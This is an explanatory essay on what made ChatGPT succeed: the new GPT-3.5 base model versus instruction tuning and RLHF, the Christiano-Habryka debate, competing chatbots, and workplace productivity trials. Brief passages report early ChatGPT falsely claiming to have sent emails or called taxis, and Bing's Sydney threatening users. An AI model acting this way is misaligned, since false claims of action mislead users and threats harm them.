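Someone who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and next used a language model in December 2022, when ChatGPT was new, encountered two changes at once. OpenAI had replaced the base model with a much better one and had trained the new model to hold a conversation. The change of base model was not obvious from OpenAI's product names, so even people who followed the field closely attributed nearly all of the improvement to the conversational training.

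### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, use OpenAI's documentation to trace the models' lineage. OpenAI sold access to the original GPT-3 as "davinci", and text-davinci-001 was the same model after instruction tuning. OpenAI then trained a new base model, code-davinci-002, on ordinary text and billions of lines of source code. All the GPT-3.5 models descend from it. Supervised tuning turned it into text-davinci-002, and reinforcement learning produced text-davinci-003, which came out two days before ChatGPT.

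*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU test and tested the original GPT-3 on it. The other scores in this table are from *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023). All scores are percentages, and a dash means that neither study gives a score.

| Model | Date | What OpenAI added | MMLU (57 subjects) | GSM8K (school maths) |
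|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | June 2020 | Original base model | 43.9 | – |
| text-davinci-001 | Jan 2022 | Instruction tuning | – | – |
| code-davinci-002 | Early 2022 | New base model, text and code | 64.5 | 66.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | Mar 2022 | Supervised instruction tuning | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 Nov 2022 | Reinforcement learning | 64.6 | – |
| ChatGPT | 30 Nov 2022 | Training on dialogue, free web page | – | – |
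| gpt-3.5-turbo | Mar 2023 | Cheaper chat model for the API | 67.3 | 74.9 |

On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, nearly nine tenths of the improvement from GPT-3 in 2020 to gpt-3.5-turbo came from the new base model. That model, code-davinci-002, scored 20.6 points higher than GPT-3 before OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions. The first round of tuning lowered its score by 4.5 points, but later tuning brought gpt-3.5-turbo to 2.8 points above the base model.

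That fraction is rough, because the studies prompted the models differently. Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-3 choose a letter straight away, while Fu and colleagues mostly report tests in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists a score of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU with five worked examples. That method is closer to the original, and the score makes the gain since 2020 slightly larger. On GSM8K the same report gives 57.1%, far below the 74.9% for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the maths scores evidently depend a lot on the prompt or the model version.

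Scores on other tests rose just as much. On DROP, the reading test with arithmetic, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 35.3 when given examples, and the GPT-4 report lists GPT-3.5 at 64.1. On HumanEval's programming problems, the GPT models of 2021 scored near zero without extra training on code, while GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. Users of the original GPT-3 could not have got the same help with code by writing better prompts. Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, later said his team quickly noticed how good the new model was at helping with code.

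In interviews for MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), ChatGPT's makers nevertheless played down what was new. Schulman said that the models' raw capabilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially", but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Both statements are about right if ChatGPT is compared with text-davinci-002, which had been on sale for eight months, but false if it is compared with the GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2020.

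Liam Fedus, another of the makers, told Heaven that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from "the same language model as InstructGPT". The name is ambiguous because OpenAI used it for tuned versions of both base models. The InstructGPT of the 2022 research paper was a tuned GPT-3, so Fedus must have meant text-davinci-002. Heaven wrongly calls the January 2022 release a version of GPT-3.5.

Customers could hardly have worked this out in 2022. The name text-davinci-002 looks like a minor update, and OpenAI did not use the name GPT-3.5 publicly until it published an index of its models for researchers. It has never disclosed the size of the GPT-3.5 base model or how much computing power was used to train it. The figure of under 2% for the computing power used in instruction tuning therefore applies only to the step from GPT-3 to the first InstructGPT, because getting from GPT-3 to ChatGPT also required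 training a new base model.

### Training on conversations

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) says it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's part. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form, mixed it with these new conversations, and tuned the model on the combined data.

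To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers talk to the resulting chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. The reward model therefore learned which reply people preferred at a given point in a conversation, whereas InstructGPT's had mostly scored replies to a single request. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scored highly, and repeated the process several times.

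Fedus told Heaven that the team had not wanted to oversell the result as a big fundamental advance, but that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman explained why to Patel in a 2024 podcast interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. The earlier models' task was to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which was so vague that it confused both the model and the people writing the training data. For chat, everyone has some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so contractors could agree more easily on what to write, which made the model's behaviour more consistent.

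He said that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, the kind of error that Anthropic's researchers had noted in 2021. OpenAI wrote roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explains that it can't do such things, and these were enough to fix the problem even for many abilities they didn't mention. He gave the figure from memory, but it fits the later finding that a base model needs very little data to change how it responds.

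The launch post compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded when asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be here. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose this example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT caught a false premise. In another conversation from the post, a programmer pastes in some code that doesn't work. ChatGPT sensibly asks for more context, but then suggests that the problem may be a channel the code never closes, even though the pasted code contains a line that closes it.

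### How the chat window helped

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the chat software sends the earlier turns again with each new message, and the model continues the whole transcript. Once a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the software has to leave out the oldest parts. API customers could have resent the earlier turns themselves by pasting each reply back into the prompt, but ChatGPT did it automatically.

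Follow-up messages make a model more useful even if its first answers are no better. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first answer is good enough 60% of the time and that each correction from the user fixes half of the remaining failures. After two corrections, 90% of requests have a good enough answer. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would still score the model at 60%. Schulman seems to have had this in mind when he told Heaven that users could get what they want "by going back and forth".

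Correcting a base model in conversation is harder, because a complaint in the transcript may lead it to write more complaints. Even for a single request, the original GPT-3 depended on small cues in the prompt. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, it mostly stopped giving usable answers. A free chat page for the 2020 model would have exposed every visitor to this sensitivity. ChatGPT's training suited its chat interface, which is one reason their effects are hard to separate.

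Schulman told Patel that a chat wrapper around text-davinci-003, without OpenAI's dialogue training, would have been "decently close" to ChatGPT, though that model was worse at facts and at knowing its own limits, and better at poetry. He also thought that outsiders could have got fairly close by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, had OpenAI allowed it, but that they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs, rather than one batch of human-written examples. These are the recollections of one man who had built the product, but they are the best available estimate of what dialogue training added to a model that already followed instructions.

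### The launch and the user counts

OpenAI did not plan ChatGPT as its main product. Schulman's team had been working on WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, and concluded that people who ask one question nearly always want to ask another. They began building a chat assistant on GPT-3.5 in 2022 and gave it to friends and family. After GPT-4 finished training in August, most of the company lost interest in chat for a while. The team stopped emphasizing web browsing because the model could already answer so many questions without it.

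OpenAI considered launching a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued against it, according to techyes (2024). Until shortly before the release, OpenAI planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5". It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to an account in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

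| Figure | Period | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million users | First five days | OpenAI's president, on Twitter | Counts people who tried it, by the company's own tally |
| "5 million-plus" users | Early 2023 | Forbes' estimate | No method given |
| 13 million visitors a day | January 2023 | Similarweb, a web analytics firm | Estimated from outside, and a visitor may not be one person |
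| 100 million monthly users | January 2023 | The bank UBS, from Similarweb's data | Same data, with a further step of estimation |

The last number became famous because UBS's analysts said they could not recall a faster rise for a consumer internet app. It is twenty times the estimate Forbes published at about the same time in *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW*. The UBS figures are at least consistent with each other. If 100 million people used ChatGPT in January and 13 million visited on an average day, each person used it on about four days that month, which is believable for a free novelty. But outside analysts can't see accounts, so they may have counted someone with a phone and a laptop as two users. Demand was also higher than use, because OpenAI's servers were often full and turned people away.

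Even the lowest of these estimates is far above what OpenAI's staff had expected and would make ChatGPT far more popular than earlier language-model products. But the estimates measure how many people came to ChatGPT, and are weak evidence of how much work it did for them. When asked what had made it spread, Leike told Heaven, "we don't understand. We don't know."

### Habryka and Christiano on the cause

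Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and led its language-model team before leaving in 2021. His January 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defended that work against the charge that it had sped up AI by making it more profitable. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because training a model to imitate good responses works nearly as well.

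Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused to read this just after the success of ChatGPT, where "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF". He thought RLHF accounted for most of that success. He argued that no other lab focused on capabilities had built the machinery for RLHF except Anthropic, which he set aside because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The two also disagreed about how much money and time the field had gained or lost because of ChatGPT.

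Christiano named three causes that he thought mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary people, whereas earlier models were for developers. It had also made ChatGPT easy to try. Finally, the public had not noticed the progress since GPT-3, "or even how good GPT-3 was", so the first two causes made ChatGPT go viral. Christiano's third cause is a capability overhang, a gap between what existing models could do and what people got from them or believed they could do. He expected that gap to close by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

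Habryka was wrong about the model. OpenAI had changed a great deal besides adding RLHF, as Christiano told him and the benchmarks show. His mistake was understandable, given how OpenAI named its models. Habryka also put the time between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, when it was almost two and a half years.

Both men believed that turning the model into an assistant mattered, and much of their argument was over whether this required reinforcement learning. Christiano's first cause is itself a kind of instruction tuning, in the broad sense, and he thought supervised training "on good dialogs" would have had a very similar effect.

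The evidence here mostly favours Christiano. Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning, was about as good as text-davinci-002, trained without it, at most of their language tasks. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Schulman said in 2024 that repeated supervised training could have come close, which also supports Christiano. But Schulman thought a simple round of imitation would fall short, and said the repeated version "looks a bit more like RL", which partly supports Habryka.

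Habryka's better argument was that RLHF gives a developer finer control over what a model refuses to say, and that controversial outputs had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots. Average scores on ordinary test questions reveal little about that control. A company concerned about its reputation cares about the worst thing its chatbot will say to a hostile user, so a method that doesn't improve MMLU scores could still affect whether the company releases the chatbot. Christiano replied that the biggest problem with the earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

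Neither Christiano nor Habryka was neutral. If RLHF made little commercial difference, Christiano's work had done little to speed up AI. Habryka had been warning for about two years that it would speed up AI. Others in the discussion described their own experience, which supported both sides. One thought the free and convenient interface explained most of the excitement. Another had tested text-davinci-002 on dialogue, found it unimpressive, and noticed on the first day that ChatGPT was much better.

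### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a few users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, made threats, and declared its love for a reporter. Habryka returned to the argument and cited this as new evidence. As far as he could tell, Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF and the result was "economically unviable", which would mean that RLHF made the difference in whether the chatbot was a viable product.

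This depends on a guess about Sydney's training that Habryka took from Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI. Branwen inferred it from Sydney's behaviour, so using that behaviour as evidence about the training method is partly circular. A commenter pointed out in reply that Sydney repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 did not do even without reinforcement learning, so Microsoft may simply have done supervised training badly. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

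Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney could also read web pages, including pages that users had written about it. It ran on a newer model, which Microsoft confirmed in March was GPT-4. According to Schulman's later account, OpenAI's first tuned versions of GPT-4 still gave "pretty unhinged outputs" at times, even though they had gone through the company's whole process for instruction following, which he called its flagship reinforcement learning effort. Sydney's behavior is therefore weak evidence that its makers had skipped RLHF, and better evidence that a strong base model behind a chat window can still be a bad product.

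### Chatbots that stayed private or failed

Four other systems from the same period help to separate the explanations, since each lacked something that ChatGPT had.

| System | Training as an assistant | Open to the public in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | Dialogue, mostly open-ended conversation | Only a limited trial | Little public use |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, with RLHF | No | Released in March 2023 |
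| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Dialogue, mostly small talk | Yes, in the US, from August | Brief attention, some of it mocking |
| Galactica (Meta) | Very little | Yes, in November | Demo withdrawn after three days |

Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. Few people could use it, so its obscurity supports Christiano's point about access but is no evidence about its quality. Google's researchers also tuned LaMDA's base model to make FLAN, which *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) compares with text-davinci-003. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN came within six points of text-davinci-003, or beat it, on six of eight language tests, though it was 32 points behind on one of the reading tests. Google's base model was therefore not hopelessly weak, at least at short reading exercises. Schulman had the impression that LaMDA was good at taking on a persona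 for fun but "was not so functional". If he was right, Google still lacked the kind of tuning that makes an assistant useful, and opening LaMDA to everyone might have produced only a popular toy.

Claude is stronger evidence that access mattered. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had used RLHF to train an early version as a helpful conversational assistant. Anthropic didn't release it, partly because it worried about starting a race. It therefore had the ingredient Habryka thought decisive months before ChatGPT came out, but the public didn't notice because they had no access to the model. Habryka had a reason to discount Anthropic as evidence that RLHF would have spread without OpenAI's researchers, but that reason doesn't apply to whether RLHF was enough to cause a sensation.

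Like ChatGPT, BlenderBot 3 had a free web page and a chat format. Meta built it on a model with 175 billion weights that it had designed to match the original GPT-3, and trained it on conversations between people. Reporters soon got it to criticise Meta's chief executive and repeat conspiracy theories, and interest faded. A free chat page was therefore not enough to keep people interested. BlenderBot 3 had both a weaker base model than ChatGPT and poorer training as an assistant, so we can't tell which explains the difference, and Christiano and Habryka could each cite it as support for their view.

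Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and reference works, on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. It invited the public to generate encyclopedia articles and literature reviews with it. Users quickly found that Galactica invented facts and citations in a confident scientific style. ChatGPT also invented things, which Schulman told Heaven was the team's biggest worry before the launch, and OpenAI's post warned of plausible answers that are wrong. But Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where a false citation is a serious failure, while OpenAI had offered a general assistant that also wrote poems and recipes. Galactica was public for only three days, which is too short to show whether people would have adopted it, but the episode suggests that the way a company presents a model affects how many mistakes people will forgive.

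The closest comparison is with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released the same week as ChatGPT. Both were built on the same family of base models and had gone through reinforcement learning, and Schulman estimated that text-davinci-003 needed only a chat wrapper to come close to ChatGPT. Price was not much of an obstacle, since its predecessor cost two cents for 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. But text-davinci-003 was available only through a service for developers, and the public ignored it. The free chat page therefore probably had more effect on the size of ChatGPT's audience than anything OpenAI did to the model in its last months of training. The model behind that page was good only because OpenAI had spent the previous two years improving the base model and learning how to tune it.

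## Workplace trials of chat assistants

Early in 2023, economists began giving a chat assistant to some workers and not to others to measure how much it helped. They found large gains on single tasks. But the best-known study of a real workplace examined a GPT-3-based tool that support staff had been using since 2020.

### Writing tasks in early 2023

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT on paid writing work two months after its launch. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each participant did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own occupation, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The other half signed up for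 a document editor, which hardly any of them used, so that both groups had to register for a tool. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing which group it came from, and participants with higher grades earned larger bonuses.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less. Grades rose by 18%. The effect of actually using ChatGPT must be somewhat larger, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and 10 to 20% of the control group did.

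Participants added very little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third of the treated group said they had submitted its first output unedited, and most of those who edited it spent no more than two minutes doing so. Their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. In effect, the model did the whole job from a description of the task. The original GPT-3 might well have continued the same description with another assignment, so instruction tuning should matter a great deal for this kind of work. Noy and Zhang could not test that because they did not include an untuned model.

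The two economists acknowledge that the tasks also suited ChatGPT unusually well. A short prompt could describe each one completely, and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, people who were using ChatGPT in their real jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it had no information about their customers or products.

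The follow-up surveys also provide some evidence of a capability overhang. Before the experiment, 70% of participants had heard of ChatGPT but only 32% had tried it. Two months later, 42% of the treated group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group. The lasting effect of a single introduction suggests that, even at the height of the publicity, many people were not using a tool they would find useful once they tried it.

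### A GPT-3 assistant in 2020

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States, in chats of about 40 minutes. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents during the chats. Only the worker saw the suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them.

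The company ran a pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020, two months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. It extended the tool to others mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Stanford's business school dates this rollout from November 2020 to February 2021, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 5% of the workers in an average team already had access in October, rising to 70% by January.

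The company did not assign access at random in the main rollout. Every user first had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two people ran these sessions, so members of the same team got the tool at different times. The researchers used these differences to estimate its effect with this equation:

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β AIᵢₜ + γ Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of customer problems that worker i resolved per hour in month t. The term δₜ captures whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and αᵢ captures how good the worker usually is. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker has access to the tool and 0 otherwise, Xᵢₜ is the worker's time in the job, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. The effect of the tool is β.

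Workers who received the tool resolved an estimated 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from an average of 1.97 before. Without αᵢ, which accounts for fixed differences between workers, the estimate is 24%, because the workers who received the tool had already been better than the others. The gain appeared in the first month and lasted. Workers finished chats faster and handled more at once, while the share of problems they resolved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed. Less skilled workers gained about 30%. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

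These results are evidence against a sudden jump in usefulness when ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. A chat assistant built on GPT-3 was making support staff about 15% more productive in the winter of 2020–21, nearly two years earlier.

However, these results are not evidence that GPT-3 was useful without tuning. The software firm that made the tool fine-tuned GPT-3 on past support chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. It then trained the model to favour empathetic and professional replies, using a method "similar in spirit" to the one used for InstructGPT. People who got access at different times may have used different versions, so it is hard to know how much of this training the first users had. But if even part of it was in place, the study suggests that tuning could make the 2020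 base model valuable at work without the advances in GPT-3.5.

The tool was also very narrow, like AI Dungeon and Copilot. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data, and it would not have helped with a press release. Its success therefore doesn't show how well any 2020 model could have handled arbitrary requests from the public.

### Consultants and the task that GPT-4 got wrong

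*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. The researchers randomly gave each consultant GPT-4 in a chat window, GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to write prompts, or no AI.

About half of the consultants worked through 18 steps of inventing a shoe for a neglected market, from brainstorming to writing a press release. On average, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster. Graders scored the answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and a lesson on prompting.

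The lesson therefore added much less than the model did. With GPT-3, a carefully written prompt gave people nearly half the gain that instruction tuning did. The comparison is loose, since a general lesson isn't equivalent to a finished prompt from an expert. Still, one would expect this result if tuning had removed most of the need for prompting skill.

The other half of the consultants had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed the problem so that GPT-4 would need human guidance to solve it. Of the consultants without AI, 84% found the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the lesson on prompting. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The paper's summary describes AI users as 19% less likely to be right, but the difference is 19 percentage points, or about 22% in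 relative terms.

Consultants with GPT-4 finished this task sooner, and their answers scored higher for coherence, but more of those answers were wrong. Imitations of ChatGPT had misled crowd workers in the same way. The researchers chose this task because the model handled it badly, so the result shows that such tasks exist in ordinary consulting but not how common they are. They used the spring 2023 version of GPT-4, and later models might well solve the task.

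### Programmers on their own projects

The experiments on writing and consulting used tasks that researchers had invented. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI. Most used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is defined as

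S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI not allowed] − 1

where E is the average, so a negative number means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Programmers took longer when they could use AI.

They also didn't notice the slowdown. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time an assistant saves them, although the freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial had underestimated their savings.

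The slowdown may not apply to many other people. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and more than half of the participants had never used that editor before. The tools are also nearly two years old. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports a change in task time of −18% for the original programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both groups probably got faster with AI, but both intervals include zero.

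METR considers even these numbers unreliable because more and more programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain is likely to be larger. Programmers apparently find AI useful enough to turn down paid work that restricts it, though those in the first trial had believed in a gain that wasn't there.

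### From faster tasks to output and pay

The effects of AI across whole firms appear much smaller than those in the trials on writing and customer support. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that did so later. Coding assistants made programmers more productive at coding, as did agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own. But software output and employment changed less than those gains would suggest.

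With agents, the main obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. In a hypothetical example, a new feature takes ten hours: four to write the code, three to review it and three for everything else. If AI halves the writing time, the total falls by 20%. If the review also takes four hours instead of three, the total falls by only 10%. A trial that timed only the writing would still measure a 50% reduction.

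National records show even smaller effects. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were expected to affect early, such as software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and compared chatbot users with similar workers who did not use chatbots.

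Chatbot users earned more, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if not, but these gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed. After accounting for this, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, for those who said they saved over an hour a day, and in all 11 occupations. Chatbot users were, however, more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers, but there were too few of them to affect the average.

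These small effects can be consistent with Noy and Zhang's 40% if an assistant helps with only part of a job. The share of all working time saved is roughly

time saved = a × u × s

where a is the share of working time spent on tasks that suit the assistant, u is the share of those tasks for which the worker uses it, and s is the time it saves on each. If s is 40%, as in the writing experiment, and one assumes that a is 15% and u is 50%, the total is 3%. An earlier version of the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) happens to give 3% as the average time saving. The values for a and u are guesses, but they show how a large effect on one task can become a small effect on a working week.

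Most of the remaining gain would not show up in Danish records of pay or hours. Of the workers who saved time, 85% spent it on other tasks, so their recorded hours would stay the same. If an employer passed on a third of a 3% gain, pay would rise by 1%, too little for the study to distinguish from zero. Some of the saved time also went into work that chatbots had created. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks workers described involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and many teachers said they now had to detect homework written by AI.

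People who reported saving more than an hour a day, about an eighth of a working day, were not paid more either, which is harder to explain. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may accept easier or more interesting work in place of a raise, that employers may not reward the use of tools they didn't introduce, or that workers overestimate the savings. The last explanation is plausible, since the programmers who thought they were 20% faster were 19% slower. But it can't be the full explanation, because hardly any of the Danish workers believed that chatbots had changed their pay.

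The Danish study compares users with non-users, so it could miss an effect that reached both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard think any such effect was small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at 20%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a sharp fall in employment among early-career workers in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which suggests that chatbots did not cause it there. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found that many firms across several countries had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or productivity.

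These findings don't show that ChatGPT was useless, because pay is a slow and indirect measure of usefulness and the Danish records end before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, no jump had appeared in pay or hours, so any claim that instruction tuning produced an abrupt jump in usefulness has to be about particular tasks.

### What the comparison groups used

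| Trial | Period | Model | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | 2020–21 | GPT-3, tuned on support chats | 15% more problems resolved per hour |
| Noy and Zhang, writing | Early 2023 | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT | 40% less time, 18% higher grades |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, product ideas | 2023 | GPT-4 | 12.2% more steps completed, 25.1% faster |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, business problem | 2023 | GPT-4 | 60–71% correct, compared with 84% without AI |
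| Becker and colleagues, programming | Early 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time |
| METR, programming | From August 2025 | Newer tools | 18% or 4% less time, neither clearly different from zero |

In all of these trials, researchers compared people who had an assistant with people who did not, which is the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to buy one. Researchers would have to compare a tuned model with its own base model to find out what made assistants useful, and compare ChatGPT with the best tool already available to find out whether it was a jump in usefulness.

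The second comparison could show that much of the time saved was not new. ChatGPT saved Noy and Zhang's participants 11 minutes per task. Suppose a template tool like Jasper, which already wrote advertising copy in 2021, would have saved them 7. Then only 4 of the 11 minutes would have been new. The 7 is invented, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 11. It would probably be higher for a press release than for a delicate email, since such tools were designed for marketing copy.

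The trials also show no trend over time. Workers using a tuned GPT-3 in 2020–21 resolved 15% more problems an hour, which means they spent about 13% less time on each. The time saved was 56% with Copilot's untuned model in 2022 and 40% with ChatGPT in 2023. These numbers mostly reflect how well each task suited its tool. The tool leaves a person much more to do in a 40-minute conversation with a frustrated business owner than in writing a toy web server.

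### An experiment that would isolate instruction tuning

Researchers could answer the question by adding a few more groups to Noy and Zhang's design. They would randomly assign participants to one of these conditions and give everyone the same writing tasks and short introduction.

| Group | Model | What participants would use |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | Their usual tools |
| Best tool of 2021 | GPT-3 | Templates with hidden prompts |
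| Old base | GPT-3 | A plain chat window |
| Old tuned | GPT-3 after instruction tuning | The same chat window |
| New base | GPT-3.5's base model | The same chat window |
| New base, prompted | GPT-3.5's base model | The same window, with a hidden prompt that describes an assistant |
| New tuned | GPT-3.5 after instruction tuning | The same chat window |

The difference between "new base" and "new tuned" is the effect of tuning on the model behind ChatGPT. The prompted group would show how much of that effect a good hidden prompt could produce without training. Comparing "new tuned" with the 2021 templates would show how far ChatGPT was ahead of what people could already buy.

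The design can also test whether tuning and better base models multiplied each other's value. If T is the average number of minutes a group takes, the relevant quantity is

[T(new base) − T(new tuned)] − [T(old base) − T(old tuned)]

If this is close to zero, tuning saved about as many minutes with either model, and the separate gains from tuning and the better base model add up to the total. If it is large and positive, tuning saved many more minutes with the better base model, so there is no single figure for the share of the gain that came from tuning alone.

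Researchers would need blind grades and a separate check for factual errors as well as completion times, because people can finish quickly with bad work. They could also let participants choose whether to use the tool on a final task, to see whether they still found it worth using after some of the novelty had worn off. Some participants should be practised prompt-writers, because a base model may be far more useful to them than to everyone else.

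A sample of about 1,900 people would probably be enough. By the standard formula, two groups of 175 people give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is a bit over 4 minutes given the spread in Noy and Zhang's data. The multiplication test involves four groups and needs about 350 people in each. The full sample would be roughly four times the size of Noy and Zhang's, which is large but feasible for an online experiment.

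Choosing the models is a bigger difficulty. Open models with both a base and a tuned version could stand in for OpenAI's, but many recent base models already behave partly like assistants. The Gemma-2 base models mostly don't, so they would be a better substitute for GPT-3.

Earlier comparisons have parts of this design, but OpenAI's contractors only judged finished outputs, and GitHub's engineers compared chat with autocomplete only informally.

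METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes close in method to the missing experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both models are tuned assistants, so the pilot doesn't measure the effect of tuning, but the same design could do so on a small scale if an untuned base model replaced one of them.

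## The investment race after ChatGPT

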